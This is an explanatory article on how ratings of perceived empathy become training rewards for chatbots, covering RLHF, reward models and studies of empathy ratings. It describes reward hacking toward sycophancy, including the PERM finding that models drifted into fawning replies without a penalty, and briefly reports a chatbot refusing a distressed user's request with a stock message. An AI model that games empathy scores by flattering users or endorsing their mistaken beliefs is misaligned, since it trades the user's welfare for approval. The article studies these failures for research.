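# Perceived empathy as a training reward for chatbots

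## From a rating of empathy to a training reward

Almost all chatbots today run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then shape how a model replies, and much of that shaping relies on human judgements, such as how empathetic a reply seems. Perceived empathy is how far a reader or recipient judges that a reply shows understanding of and care for the person's feelings, whatever produced the reply. It becomes a training reward when a developer turns that judgement into a score and trains the model to earn higher scores.

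*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that nearly a quarter of U.S. adults, and more than one in eight adolescents and young adults, use language models for mental health support. Someone in distress has good reason to want a kind reply, but a developer can measure how kind a reply sounds far more easily than how well the person fares afterwards.

### What a rating of empathy records

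The word "empathy" covers several things that usually go together in people. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, separate perspective taking (working out what another person thinks or feels), experience sharing (feeling some of it oneself) and empathic concern (an emotional response that brings a wish to relieve the suffering). A nurse may understand a patient's fear without feeling afraid, and a friend may share someone's panic without helping. Wenger and colleagues hold that an AI system has no emotional experience, so it cannot share a feeling and has no genuine motive to help. They also describe the view of other researchers, who give more weight to whether the recipient feels cared for than to the feelings and motives behind the words.

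Researchers who use rating forms set that dispute aside. In Wenger and colleagues' experiments, participants read a reply and marked on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as "The response was empathetic" and "Reading this response makes me feel validated". Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, had people score replies to somebody else's experience on whether they reflected the emotional state in the message, were compassionate, and were impersonal. All these items measure the impression a text made on a reader, not whether the writer understood, shared or cared about anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can produce language that reads as caring while only predicting text.

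The rater may be the recipient (the person whose problem the reply answers) or a third party. Developers often hire third parties, most of whom are lay raters (people without professional training in care or counselling).

Warmth is related to empathy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. A cheerful answer about train times can be warm without addressing anyone's feelings, but in emotional conversations warmth and empathy overlap heavily.

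Perceived empathy has some value of its own. *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, an online experiment, cites research in which people found difficult feedback easier to consider once they felt understood. A developer who ignored perceived empathy altogether could build a chatbot that gives sound advice but whose users don't follow it.

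### Validation and endorsement

Psychotherapists use "validation" in a fairly exact sense. *The who and what of validation* explains it as telling a person that their responses make sense and are understandable in their situation. Validation does not require endorsement, which is agreement with the person's beliefs or plans.

Suppose a man writes: "My colleague left me off the invitation. I'm furious, and I know he did it to humiliate me." A validating reply might be: "Being left off a list like that stings, and it makes sense that you're furious." An endorsing reply might be: "You should be furious. He set out to humiliate you." Both acknowledge his anger, but only the endorsing reply treats his guess about his colleague's motive as a fact. For this reason, dialectical behaviour therapy, which relies heavily on validation, pairs it with a skill called "Check the facts". *Emotion Regulation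 in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* gives the inference the skill should interrupt: "If I am angry, he must have done something wrong".

Researchers can measure comfort and endorsement separately. Chi and colleagues scored 8,930 model replies to Reddit posts on nine behaviours, which fell into three groups: soothing, reframing and endorsing. The correlation between soothing and endorsing was 0.04, so more comforting replies were hardly more likely to take the user's side. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often replies that take an explicit stance endorse what the user did or plans to do.

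Rating scales do not always distinguish between validating a person's feelings and agreeing with the person. The responsiveness scale that Ovsyannikova and colleagues used lists both under "validation". A reply can gain points for either, and a developer who sees only the total cannot tell which.

Endorsement is often right, since people are sometimes treated unfairly and deserve to be told so. The problem is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or affirming users when the facts or their interests do not warrant it.

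### How a judgement becomes training

Developers usually train models on human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start with a model that can continue text and teach it to answer questions by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further to imitate example replies. They then ask people to judge the model's replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this process for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one. Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded between six and thirty-six pairwise comparisons.

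Preference data measure perceived empathy directly when the developer asks labellers for the more caring reply, but to an unknown degree when the developer asks for the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply advises practice and sleep and tells the user to stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the reaction normal, suggests one practice run and advises choosing one or two main points. A labeller who prefers the warmer reply may have liked the sympathy or the more specific plan, and the recorded choice doesn't show which.

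People cannot read every reply that a model writes during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgements. It assigns each reply a number r. In the common Bradley–Terry form, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe, the difference between two numbers gives the chance that a person prefers one reply to the other:

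P(reply 1 preferred to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If reply 1 scores one point higher than reply 2, the reward model predicts that labellers will prefer it in about 73% of comparisons. With a two-point lead, the figure is about 88%. Training adjusts the model until these predictions fit the labellers' choices. It uses no information about what happened to the user later.

One way to use the scores is rejection sampling, in which the model writes several replies to each prompt and learns to imitate the one with the highest score. Another is reinforcement learning, in which, over many rounds, the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Lambert stresses that imitation trains the model to reproduce particular text piece by piece, while reinforcement compares whole replies and also pushes the model away from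 poor ones. Direct preference optimization trains on the pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a variant of it.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The training algorithm then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the replies that the new model writes. A reply that the new model is ten times as likely to produce as the starting model was contributes 2.3 to the logarithm, and at β = 0.1 this costs 0.23 points of reward. A large β keeps the model close to where it began. The InstructGPT researchers added such a penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". It restrains change of every kind, though. If the starting model was curt,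 the penalty resists new kindness and new flattery alike.

### Proxies, over-optimization and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a developer optimizes in place of the real goal. Here the goal is user welfare, meaning how well the user's life goes as a result of the reply, including effects the user does not notice when rating it. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for chatbots optimized for long-term well-being, points out that such outcomes arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so training uses plentiful signals such as engagement and "emotional resonance" instead.

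Wang and colleagues write the true objective as r\* and the proxy as r̃, and call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. They define reward hacking as training that shifts the model towards replies that maximize r̃ while r\* gets worse. This can happen without any intent on the model's part, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. They list sycophancy, wordiness and inflated politeness among the simplest forms. These surface features tend to accompany good replies and are easier for the model to produce than a better answer.

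Over-optimization usually means that optimizing a proxy improves the true objective at first, then makes it worse once the correlation between the two breaks down. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects this to Goodhart's law, often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Over-optimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. As Lambert explains, an over-optimized model earns more reward on new prompts too, but the reward never quite measured the right thing. Lambert also describes a 2022 experiment that shows the effect, in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half and used only one of the two to train the chatbot. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the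 other.

The drift penalty is widely used, but it is unclear how much it helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments that used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, so that researchers could track the true score and the proxy score separately. The penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given distance from the starting model, but did not measurably improve the true score at that distance. Larger models gained less from the optimization and over-optimized by about the same amount. Lambert, writing later and more generally, holds that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimization at a given distance, but requires more training steps. The experiments are stronger evidence, though they cover only one artificial setting. In that setting, the penalty worked more like stopping training early than like fixing the reward.

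### Four replies to one message

Suppose a user writes, "My sister forgot my birthday, so I'm cutting her off for good. I'm right, aren't I?" The model produces four candidate replies, each with a made-up empathy rating E and welfare score W out of 10.

| Reply | E | W |
|---|---|---|
| A. "That's so hurtful, and yes, you're right. You owe her nothing after this." | 9 | 2 |
| B. "Being forgotten by your own sister hurts. Has she done this before, or could something else have been going on that day?" | 8 | 8 |
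| C. "Sorry about your birthday. I wouldn't cut her off over it. Call her first." | 6 | 7 |
| D. "Forgetting a date is no reason to end a relationship. You are overreacting." | 3 | 5 |

A developer who selects on E alone picks A, which scores one point higher than B on E but six points lower on W. The raters have not made an absurd mistake, since they like B very much and rightly mark D down. The damage comes from the selection rule, which picks only the top-rated reply, however small its lead.

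Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty does the same thing gradually. Suppose the starting model is rather cold and writes A 5% of the time, B 15%, C 30% and D 50%. If E is the reward, the solution to the objective given earlier makes the new probability of each reply proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(E/β). Weakening the penalty gives these results.

| Penalty | A | B | C | D | Average E | Average W |
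|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| β = 3 | 15% | 32% | 33% | 20% | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| β = 1 | 41% | 45% | 12% | 1% | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| β = 0.25 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 8.9 | 2.3 |

Mild training raises average welfare slightly, mostly because the model gives the cold reply less often. Stronger training shifts the model from B to A, and average welfare falls well below where it started. Average empathy rises throughout, so a developer who watches only E would see steady progress. The early gain in welfare also depends on how often the model wrote each reply before training. If it had written all four equally often, average welfare would have fallen from the start.

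Because the numbers in this example are invented, we can't use them to tell how often real replies follow this pattern. In many conversations, the reply that people find most caring may also serve them best, in which case selecting on E does no harm. To find out how often the pattern occurs, we would need real replies scored on both E and W, and W is hard to measure. Chi and colleagues, whose framework separates comfort from endorsement, measured properties of the replies but not what happened to people afterwards.

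Perceived empathy can enter training in three places. A developer can rewrite replies in the training examples to sound more caring, and the model learns to imitate them without any score. A reward model, or another language model acting as judge, can give points for empathy. Developers can also train on product metrics such as heart reactions, thumbs-up clicks and return visits, which users supply without being asked about empathy.

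## What people reward when they rate a reply as empathetic

However perceived empathy enters training, the developer relies on somebody's impression that a reply was caring. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied that impression mostly by comparing chatbot replies with human ones. They did not have chatbot training in mind, but they learned a good deal about what raises or lowers empathy ratings.

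### Chatbots against health professionals

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies, published in 2023 and 2024, that used material from real patients to compare chatbots built on language models with doctors, nurses and other health workers. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. The two exceptions were both from dermatology.

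They then pooled 13 studies, all on ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and arrived at a standardized mean difference of 0.87 in the chatbot's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. This measure puts studies with different rating scales on a common footing:

d = (mean chatbot rating − mean human rating) / standard deviation of the ratings

The average chatbot reply scored 0.87 standard deviations above the average human reply, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average chatbot reply scores higher than about 81% of the professionals' replies, and a randomly chosen chatbot reply scores higher than a randomly chosen professional's reply 73% of the time. Howcroft and colleagues translate the difference into roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

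The results behind the average vary widely. In one dermatology study the difference was −0.99, which would give the chatbot a 24% chance of scoring higher in a random pairing, while in a study of patient complaints it was 2.08, or a 93% chance. Howcroft and colleagues put I², the share of variation between studies that chance does not explain, at 97%. Their account of the pooling is also inconsistent, because they say they left out two studies to avoid counting data twice but include both among the thirteen results they list.

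These results cover only text, and only models that OpenAI has long since replaced. Professionals answered their own patients with access to their records in only two of the 15 studies. Several others used replies that doctors had written to strangers on public forums, probably in their spare time. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, covers eight studies of empathy and reaches much the same conclusion, but it adds little independent support because it shares some of its studies with the earlier review.

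Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people who were trying to comfort someone, which a doctor answering a medical question may not be. In four experiments, 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad personal experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. The human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten lay writers in the first two experiments, and from five Toronto crisis line responders in the last two. Against the crisis responders, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 for compassion on a five-point scale and the humans averaged 3.47. In the fourth experiment, where all participants knew who had written each reply, the scores were 3.91 and 3.41. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

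Crisis responders train for telephone calls, where they can ask questions and hear the caller's voice, so a single written paragraph gives them little chance to use their skill. The selected lay writers also received compassion ratings no lower than those of the crisis responders. Either the training adds nothing to a short written reply, or ratings of this kind do not measure what it adds.

### What readers believe about the author

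Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, separated the effect of a reply's text on perceived empathy from the effect of the reader's belief about who wrote it. They took 65 patient questions from a Reddit forum, each with a physician's reply and a ChatGPT reply from an earlier study. They asked 1,454 people to imagine they were the patient, read one reply and rate its empathy out of five. The researchers varied both who wrote the reply and who participants were told had written it.

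| | Readers told "chatbot" | Readers told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician's reply | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Switching from a physician's text to a chatbot's raised the empathy rating by about one point, roughly three times the gain of about 0.3 from switching the stated author from chatbot to physician. The best-rated combination was a chatbot's reply under a physician's name. The label effect is less certain because Ruben and colleagues dropped people who could not correctly recall the stated author, leaving 476 readers in the "chatbot" groups and 978 in the "physician" groups. If people were assigned evenly at first, these exclusions may have made the two sets of readers less comparable.

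Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience and read an AI-written reply that they believed came from either an AI system or another participant. Those who believed a human had written the reply rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic. Rubin and colleagues also found the effect with short and long replies and with several models. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first experiment with a different model and 272 participants and found a difference of 0.47.

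The size of the penalty depends on what the reply expresses. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes how Rubin and colleagues prompted the model to stress understanding, shared feeling or care. Readers rated replies that stressed understanding almost the same under both labels, but rated those that stressed shared feeling or care higher when they thought a person had written them.

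A Bradley–Terry reward model learns only from differences between replies, so an AI label that lowered every rating by the same amount would not affect it. But the label may lower some ratings more than others. Raters who do not know the author might score "It makes sense that the silence since your interview is wearing you down" and "My heart aches along with yours" equally, while a user who knows that a chatbot wrote both may discount only the second. A developer who collects ratings from people unaware of the author, as nearly all the studies in the meta-analysis did, would then over-reward the model for claiming feelings. Ratings from people who know that they are reading a chatbot should reduce this error, but a reply can still score higher by making the user forget that the author is a machine. Both points are inferences from rating experiments, and none of the studies involved training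 a model.

People may also want something from a human that ratings of the text don't measure. Wenger and colleagues had participants choose on each trial between a deck marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", with replies that really came from the marked source. Participants chose the human deck more often but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they received. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of such research, reports the same preference for humans even when people had to wait for one. In one of Rubin and colleagues' studies, some participants waited for a person to read what they had written, even though that person would not reply.

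### Effort, length and phrases of concern

Ruben and colleagues also had eleven trained students score the replies on thirteen features. The students did not know that a chatbot had written any of them. The largest difference was that physicians' replies seemed more hurried (d = 1.82). Chatbot replies contained more signs of active listening (1.57), more collaborative language (1.56) and more medical information (1.28). The differences were smaller for validating the patient's emotions (0.79), praising the patient for seeking help (0.66) and reassurance (0.44). Readers may have responded to apparent effort as much as to sympathy.

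Length is an obvious sign of effort, and chatbots in these comparisons usually wrote more. One study in Howcroft and colleagues' review tested full and brief ChatGPT replies to questions about breast reconstruction. The full and brief replies combined scored significantly higher than the surgical staff's, but the brief ones alone did not. The study may have been too small to detect an advantage for the brief replies. Howcroft and colleagues cite one other study in which longer replies earned higher empathy ratings.

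In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), however, employees of a large technology company rated chatbot replies in their own conversations, and reply length had no significant effect on the ratings. The replies were already long, averaging about 1,370 characters. Extra length may help only short replies, or people with a task to finish may care less about length than onlookers do. Developers should probably test for a length effect in their own data before assuming one.

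Phrases of concern are even easier for a model to produce. Ruben and colleagues print one pair of replies to a 28-year-old who was "freaking out" about a possible narrowing of the aorta after reading that untreated people live to 35 on average. The physician explained that the figure describes people who never receive treatment and that the patient probably had none of the serious complications yet. ChatGPT said it was sorry, called the anxiety understandable, gave general facts about the condition, and suggested a mental health professional, but it never addressed the number that had frightened the patient. Whatever ratings this pair received, the chatbot's reply contains more caring phrases, but a reader looking for evidence of having listened could well prefer the physician's.

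Such phrases only partly explain empathy ratings. Ruben and colleagues grouped the coded features and used them to predict the ratings. The groups accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings among physicians' replies but only 22% among the chatbot's. The lower figure is the relevant one for training, which compares a chatbot's replies with one another. Features such as validation and reassurance still predicted higher ratings for the chatbot's replies, so a model can gain by adding them, but the coded features left most of the variation in those ratings unexplained.

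Raters may also fail to separate empathy from general approval. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern as ratings of empathy. Under the "chatbot" label, for instance, ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.94 for quality and the physicians' 3.10. A pleasant manner may have led readers to rate the information more highly. Or the chatbot's replies may have been better, since they gave more medical information. Ruben and colleagues did not check whether that information was correct, so we cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Preference data have the same ambiguity when labellers only pick the better reply.

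### Who rates, and on what scale

In all 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the raters were observers who had not asked the question themselves. They included patients with the same illness, clinicians, students and members of the public, and these groups do not always agree. In a lupus study comparing ChatGPT with rheumatologists, patients who read the replies in English rated ChatGPT 1.32 points higher on a ten-point scale, while rheumatologists rated it only 0.13 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For the replies in Chinese, the rheumatologists saw a clear difference but the patients did not. In one of the dermatology studies, physicians rated other physicians' replies significantly higher than ChatGPT's. Lay raters also rated the physicians' replies higher, but not significantly.

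The same pattern appears when recipients rather than observers rate the replies, at least for one reply at a time. Wenger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people wrote about a complex situation in their own lives and received a reply from a human or an AI system. The recipients felt more heard and better understood when the reply came from AI, but again gave lower ratings to replies labeled as AI.

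Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated rating scales, which no one had shown to measure empathy consistently and separately from other things. Most asked a single question. One asked how "empathetic or friendly" the reply was, and another asked for "empathy or bedside manner", so a rater could give a high mark for friendliness alone. Only three studies reported any test of reliability. The one study with a validated instrument, the CARE scale for medical consultations, found a difference of 0.15, the smallest of those that favoured a chatbot. This is weak evidence that better scales would remove the advantage, because the study used GPT-3.5 and only four patient emails, and the scale was designed for face-to-face consultations.

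Some disagreement between raters comes from lasting differences between people. In Suh and colleagues' data, the measured features of the user, chatbot and conversation explained about 29% of the variation in empathy ratings, and adding which participant gave the rating raised this to about 50%. People who trusted AI more gave higher scores. A developer can average out one-off quirks by hiring more raters, but this won't remove a taste that most raters share, such as a liking for unhurried prose, and a model trained on their ratings will learn to cater to it. Averaging also doesn't help users whose idea of a caring reply differs from the majority's.

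### One reply or a whole conversation

Suh and colleagues come closest to showing how perceived empathy works in ordinary use. Over about four weeks, 109 employees held 695 conversations with one of four chatbots, built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, whenever they wanted help with a task, a work problem or a personal matter. After each conversation, they rated every reply on overall empathy and on seven aspects of it, including whether the chatbot understood their feelings and point of view and remembered what they had said earlier. They then rated the conversation as a whole. These models are old too, and the participants, most of whom liked AI, were not representative of users in general.

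Conversations averaged ten turns. When a user marked a single reply as poor, their overall empathy rating was 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale, after adjusting for the chatbot, the topic and the user's characteristics. The unadjusted difference was very large (d = 1.14). Part of the difference arises because the same person rated the replies and then the conversation, and so recorded the same annoyance twice. Even so, a developer who rewards the average score of separate replies would underestimate how much one bad reply lowers the rating of the whole conversation.

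The users' comments explain why some sympathetic wording failed. One participant told the chatbot that its seven suggestions were overwhelming. When it apologized and offered three more, the participant called the empathy "superficial". Another, who felt guilty and heartbroken about suing a sister, received a standard message that expressed sorrow for how the user felt, then declined to help. The participant described the exchange as a cry for help met with a refusal. A third felt heard because the chatbot recalled that walks with the dog had become shorter. An observer who sees only one message and one reply cannot judge whether the chatbot has remembered anything.

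The seven ratings of a whole conversation were closely correlated, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 (the value approaches 1 when people answer a set of questions alike). Overall empathy also correlated at 0.62 with whether users thought they had completed their task. Users may have applied a general sense that the conversation went well to every question. Or help with the problem may be a large part of what feels caring, in which case the correlation is not an error. Either way, a developer cannot assume that a higher empathy score reflects better emotional support in particular.

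Replacing users with an automatic rater introduces its own errors. Suh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full text of 672 of the conversations and asked it to predict the users' empathy scores. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the users' scores and matched their rounded scores 48.7% of the time. Always answering "very good" would have matched 46.7% of the time, because 314 of the conversations had that rounded score. The users' explanations often depended on expectations they had never typed, so a model that understood the text better might not predict their scores much more accurately.

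### What a high rating supports

There is a good case for taking these ratings seriously despite the errors. Feeling understood makes difficult feedback easier to consider, and it is also valuable in itself. Rubin and colleagues found that readers thought replies labeled as human were more empathic, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. Experts also cannot overrule recipients on whether they felt understood. If a woman writes about her father's death and says the reply made her feel understood, a psychologist who finds the reply formulaic cannot tell her that it didn't.

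A chatbot user is the authority on how she felt when she read a reply, but not on whether the chatbot described her situation accurately or whether its advice will serve her. A hired labeller who reads her message afterwards can only guess how she felt. This supports asking recipients to rate replies, but most of the comparative evidence, and much of the preference data used for training, comes from third parties.

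A high score from third parties is evidence that readers of that kind see care in the text, compared with whatever else they read. A high score from a recipient supports a stronger conclusion, that the person felt understood. Neither is evidence about health or later well-being. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point about the meta-analysis in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, arguing that it does not establish "better longitudinal care". Howcroft and colleagues themselves call the clinical relevance uncertain, but they also infer that text-based chatbots are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. That inference goes too far, because none of their raters was the patient and one cold reply can spoil a conversation.

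Ratings are probably most informative at the low end. The participant who was suing a sister had identified a real failure, one worth training away. At the high end, 604 of the 672 conversations averaged "good" or "very good", which leaves little room on the scale to separate a kind reply from a kind and useful one. A half-point lead there could come from a better grasp of the problem, but it could just as easily come from a less hurried style or a rater who trusts AI, and the reward would be the same in each case.

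## Building empathy into training: warm rewrites, judge scores and simulated users

People cannot rate every training reply, and live users can react only once a product is running. Researchers who train chatbots for emotional support therefore often use other language models to write example replies or to score replies.

### Imitating warmer replies

The simplest procedure needs no score. A developer can:

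1. collect conversations with ordinary replies;
2. ask a language model to rewrite each reply so that it sounds warmer but keeps its information;
3. discard rewrites that changed the content or sound artificial;
4. fine-tune the chatbot to imitate the rest.

Ibrahim and colleagues used warm rewrites to study accuracy and sycophancy, and their results come later. The second and third steps need care. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *PEER* that dialogues rewritten by a language model drifted towards a uniform style, so they had GPT-4o rewrite each dialogue to fit a personality chosen at random from a group of similar ones, then filtered out inconsistent results. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) rewrote only replies rated 3 or lower out of 5, because rewriting those rated 4 or 5 often made them less coherent or less empathetic, and occasionally lowered their rating to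 3.

A model trained to imitate example replies has no score to game, but it copies whatever habits the examples have. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on empathetic replies and tested it on EQ-Bench3, where a language model grades emotional intelligence out of 100. Training on replies written by people lowered the score from 60.1 to 38.2, which they attribute to the uneven quality of those replies. Training on replies from GPT-4o-mini raised the warmth grade from 10.4 to 11.2 out of 20 but still lowered the overall score slightly, to 58.8. The grading model may also give higher scores to prose like its own.

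### Scores from a judge model

PERM replaces imitation with reinforcement learning. It follows the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard's account of empathy as a cycle, in which a supporter takes in what someone is going through, expresses that understanding, and the other person receives it. In training, the model gets a user's message with a short description of the user and the situation. It writes an analysis of the user's feelings, then a reply. GPT-4o-mini then gives three scores from 1 to 5:

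- *resonation*, for how well the analysis grasps the user's state and its causes;
- *expression*, for how naturally and warmly the reply conveys concern;
- *reception*, for how far the reply meets the user's underlying need, with the judge told to imagine being the user.

After scaling each score to between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues combine them by their harmonic mean:

empathy reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

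They do not give the scaling formula. The obvious choice is (s − 1)/4, which maps 1 to 0 and 5 to 1. If they used it, a reply that scores 5 for resonation, 5 for expression and 2 for reception has scaled scores of 1, 1 and 0.25. The harmonic mean is 3/(1 + 1 + 4) = 0.50, while the arithmetic mean is 0.75.

| Resonation, expression, reception | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
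| 4, 4, 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5, 5, 3 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The arithmetic mean gives the warm reply that misses the need the same score as one that does fairly well on everything. The harmonic mean gives it a lower score because it divides by the sum of the reciprocals, and a small number has a large reciprocal. Here the low reception score accounts for 4 of the 6 in that sum. More warmth hardly helps such a reply. Raising expression from 4 to 5 while reception stays at 2 adds less than 0.03 to the reward, but raising reception from 2 to 3 adds 0.25. The size of the penalty depends on the scaling. If the researchers had divided each score by five instead, the warm reply would get 0.67, against an arithmetic mean of 0.80.

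A model could still learn to please all three scores with gushing replies, so PERM adds a fourth, from a "bystander". This judge gives up to 20 points each for useful content, clear structure, efficiency, neutrality and accuracy, with instructions not to reward emotional expressiveness. The total, scaled to between 0 and 1, enters as a penalty:

total reward = empathy reward + 0.5 × (bystander score − 1)

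Wang and colleagues tried bystander weights other than 0.5 and found that when the weight was low or zero, the model drifted into "ingratiating or fawning responses" that did not solve the user's problem. This is a clear example of reward hacking in an empathy reward. On EQ-Bench3, removing the bystander raised the warmth grade from 12.7 to 13.1 but lowered the overall score from 66.6 to 64.9. A weight of 1.0 made the model cautious and slowed its learning. The overall scores at weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 were 66.2, 66.6 and 66.4, which is weak evidence for choosing exactly 0.5.

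With the bystander included, PERM raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on EQ-Bench3 from 60.1 to 66.6, while training with a leading general-purpose reward model raised it to 62.3. PERM training took under six hours on four graphics processors and cost less than $30 in judge fees. Sixty-eight people also compared replies. On EQ-Bench3 scenarios, 72.2% of choices favoured PERM over the general-purpose reward model for handling the situation well. On messages like those used in training, the two tied for empathy at 50.0%, a weaker result than the 70% preference reported in the paper's abstract.

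The rubrics also encourage the model to find a hidden need in every message, because the judge reserves reception scores of 4 and 5 for replies that address one. In one published example, a user named Emily writes only that her baby is sleeping and the house is peaceful. The trained model calls such moments "a little bittersweet" and tells her she deserves this peace. Wang and colleagues read this as sensitivity to her exhaustion, and the prompt did describe the quiet as rare. But a real user who typed the same sentence might just be content.

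A score of 5 for reception also requires that the user feel grateful and eager to keep talking. The reply to Emily ends with two questions, which may be kind, but the rubric would reward them for prolonging the conversation even if she had planned to nap.

Accuracy carries little weight in PERM's reward. It accounts for 20 of the bystander's 100 points, and the bystander's total counts at half strength, so a reply with no marks for accuracy and full marks on the other four criteria would lose 0.10. With resonation and expression at 5, moving reception from 2 to 3 raises the reward by 0.25. A strict judge might also mark a false reply down on other criteria, but GPT-4o-mini can check facts only against its own knowledge. Independent researchers have since trained with PERM's reward, and their results belong with the evidence on accuracy and agreement.

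PEER's judge gives half a point for each of three correct reasoning steps (reading the history, inferring the emotion, choosing a strategy), half a point if the final reply is at least as good as a reference reply, and one point for the right format. A model can therefore earn 2.5 of 3 points with a reply that is worse than the reference. There is some support for relying on the reasoning steps, since human annotators agreed more on whether a step was correct (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on which reply was better (0.56). Wang, Liu and colleagues also reduce the reward for replies that resemble earlier ones, because reinforcement learning tends to push a model towards a few stock phrases.

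### Learned reward models and their shortcuts

PERM's judge is a general model following written instructions. A developer can instead train a reward model on examples, and the choice of examples then determines which shortcuts the chatbot can use to score well. Echo-N1, a companion chatbot, uses two such reward models, one for empathy and one for how human a reply sounds.

The human-likeness model learns to tell human writing from machine writing. Zhang and colleagues report that training it without the surrounding conversation led to chatbot replies that sounded human but made no sense in context. The reward model had learned surface style, so the chatbot could earn a high reward through style alone. The researchers changed the training data in two ways. In some dialogues between people, they replaced the last reply with a machine's, so that the reward model had to judge how well a reply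 fitted. In others, they replaced the user's last message with one from a different conversation, so that the human reply was still fluent but no longer fitted the message before it.

For empathy, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer the user's personality and preferences, then write replies and grade them from 1 to 5. They doubted that hired annotators could judge on a user's behalf, since annotators tend to drift towards their own tastes. The people who had originally annotated each dialogue checked the results. The researchers then paired a rewritten "golden" reply with lower-graded ones to form the preference data. But if only the preferred replies have passed through the rewriter, a reward model can learn to recognize the rewriter's polish instead of better understanding.

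During reinforcement learning, an empathetic reply earns +1 only if it beats a fixed reference reply of middling quality. Once a reply clearly beats the reference, adding more affection doesn't increase its reward, whereas an open-ended score can keep rising, but the chatbot can still win the comparison for the wrong reason.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two kinds of reward model and reported that they affected stability and generalization differently. Scalar models output only a number, while generative models write out a judgement that software turns into a score. A developer can read a written judgement and notice that it praises flattery, which a number alone wouldn't reveal.

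### A simulated user's mood

A judge that sees one reply cannot tell whether a hard question paid off three turns later. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, reward whole conversations with a simulated user. The simulator is a language model that plays a character with a personality, a detailed background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the chatbot, it

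1. generates the character's inner thoughts about the reply;
2. updates an emotion score between 0 and 100;
3. writes the character's next message to match.

The conversation ends when the character's goal is met, the emotion score falls to zero or the turn limit is reached. The reward is the final score divided by 100. If the score drops from 50 to 30 after an awkward question and then climbs to 85, the reward is 0.85, the same as for a conversation that rose steadily to 85. The chatbot can therefore say something unwelcome without losing reward, provided the score recovers by the end.

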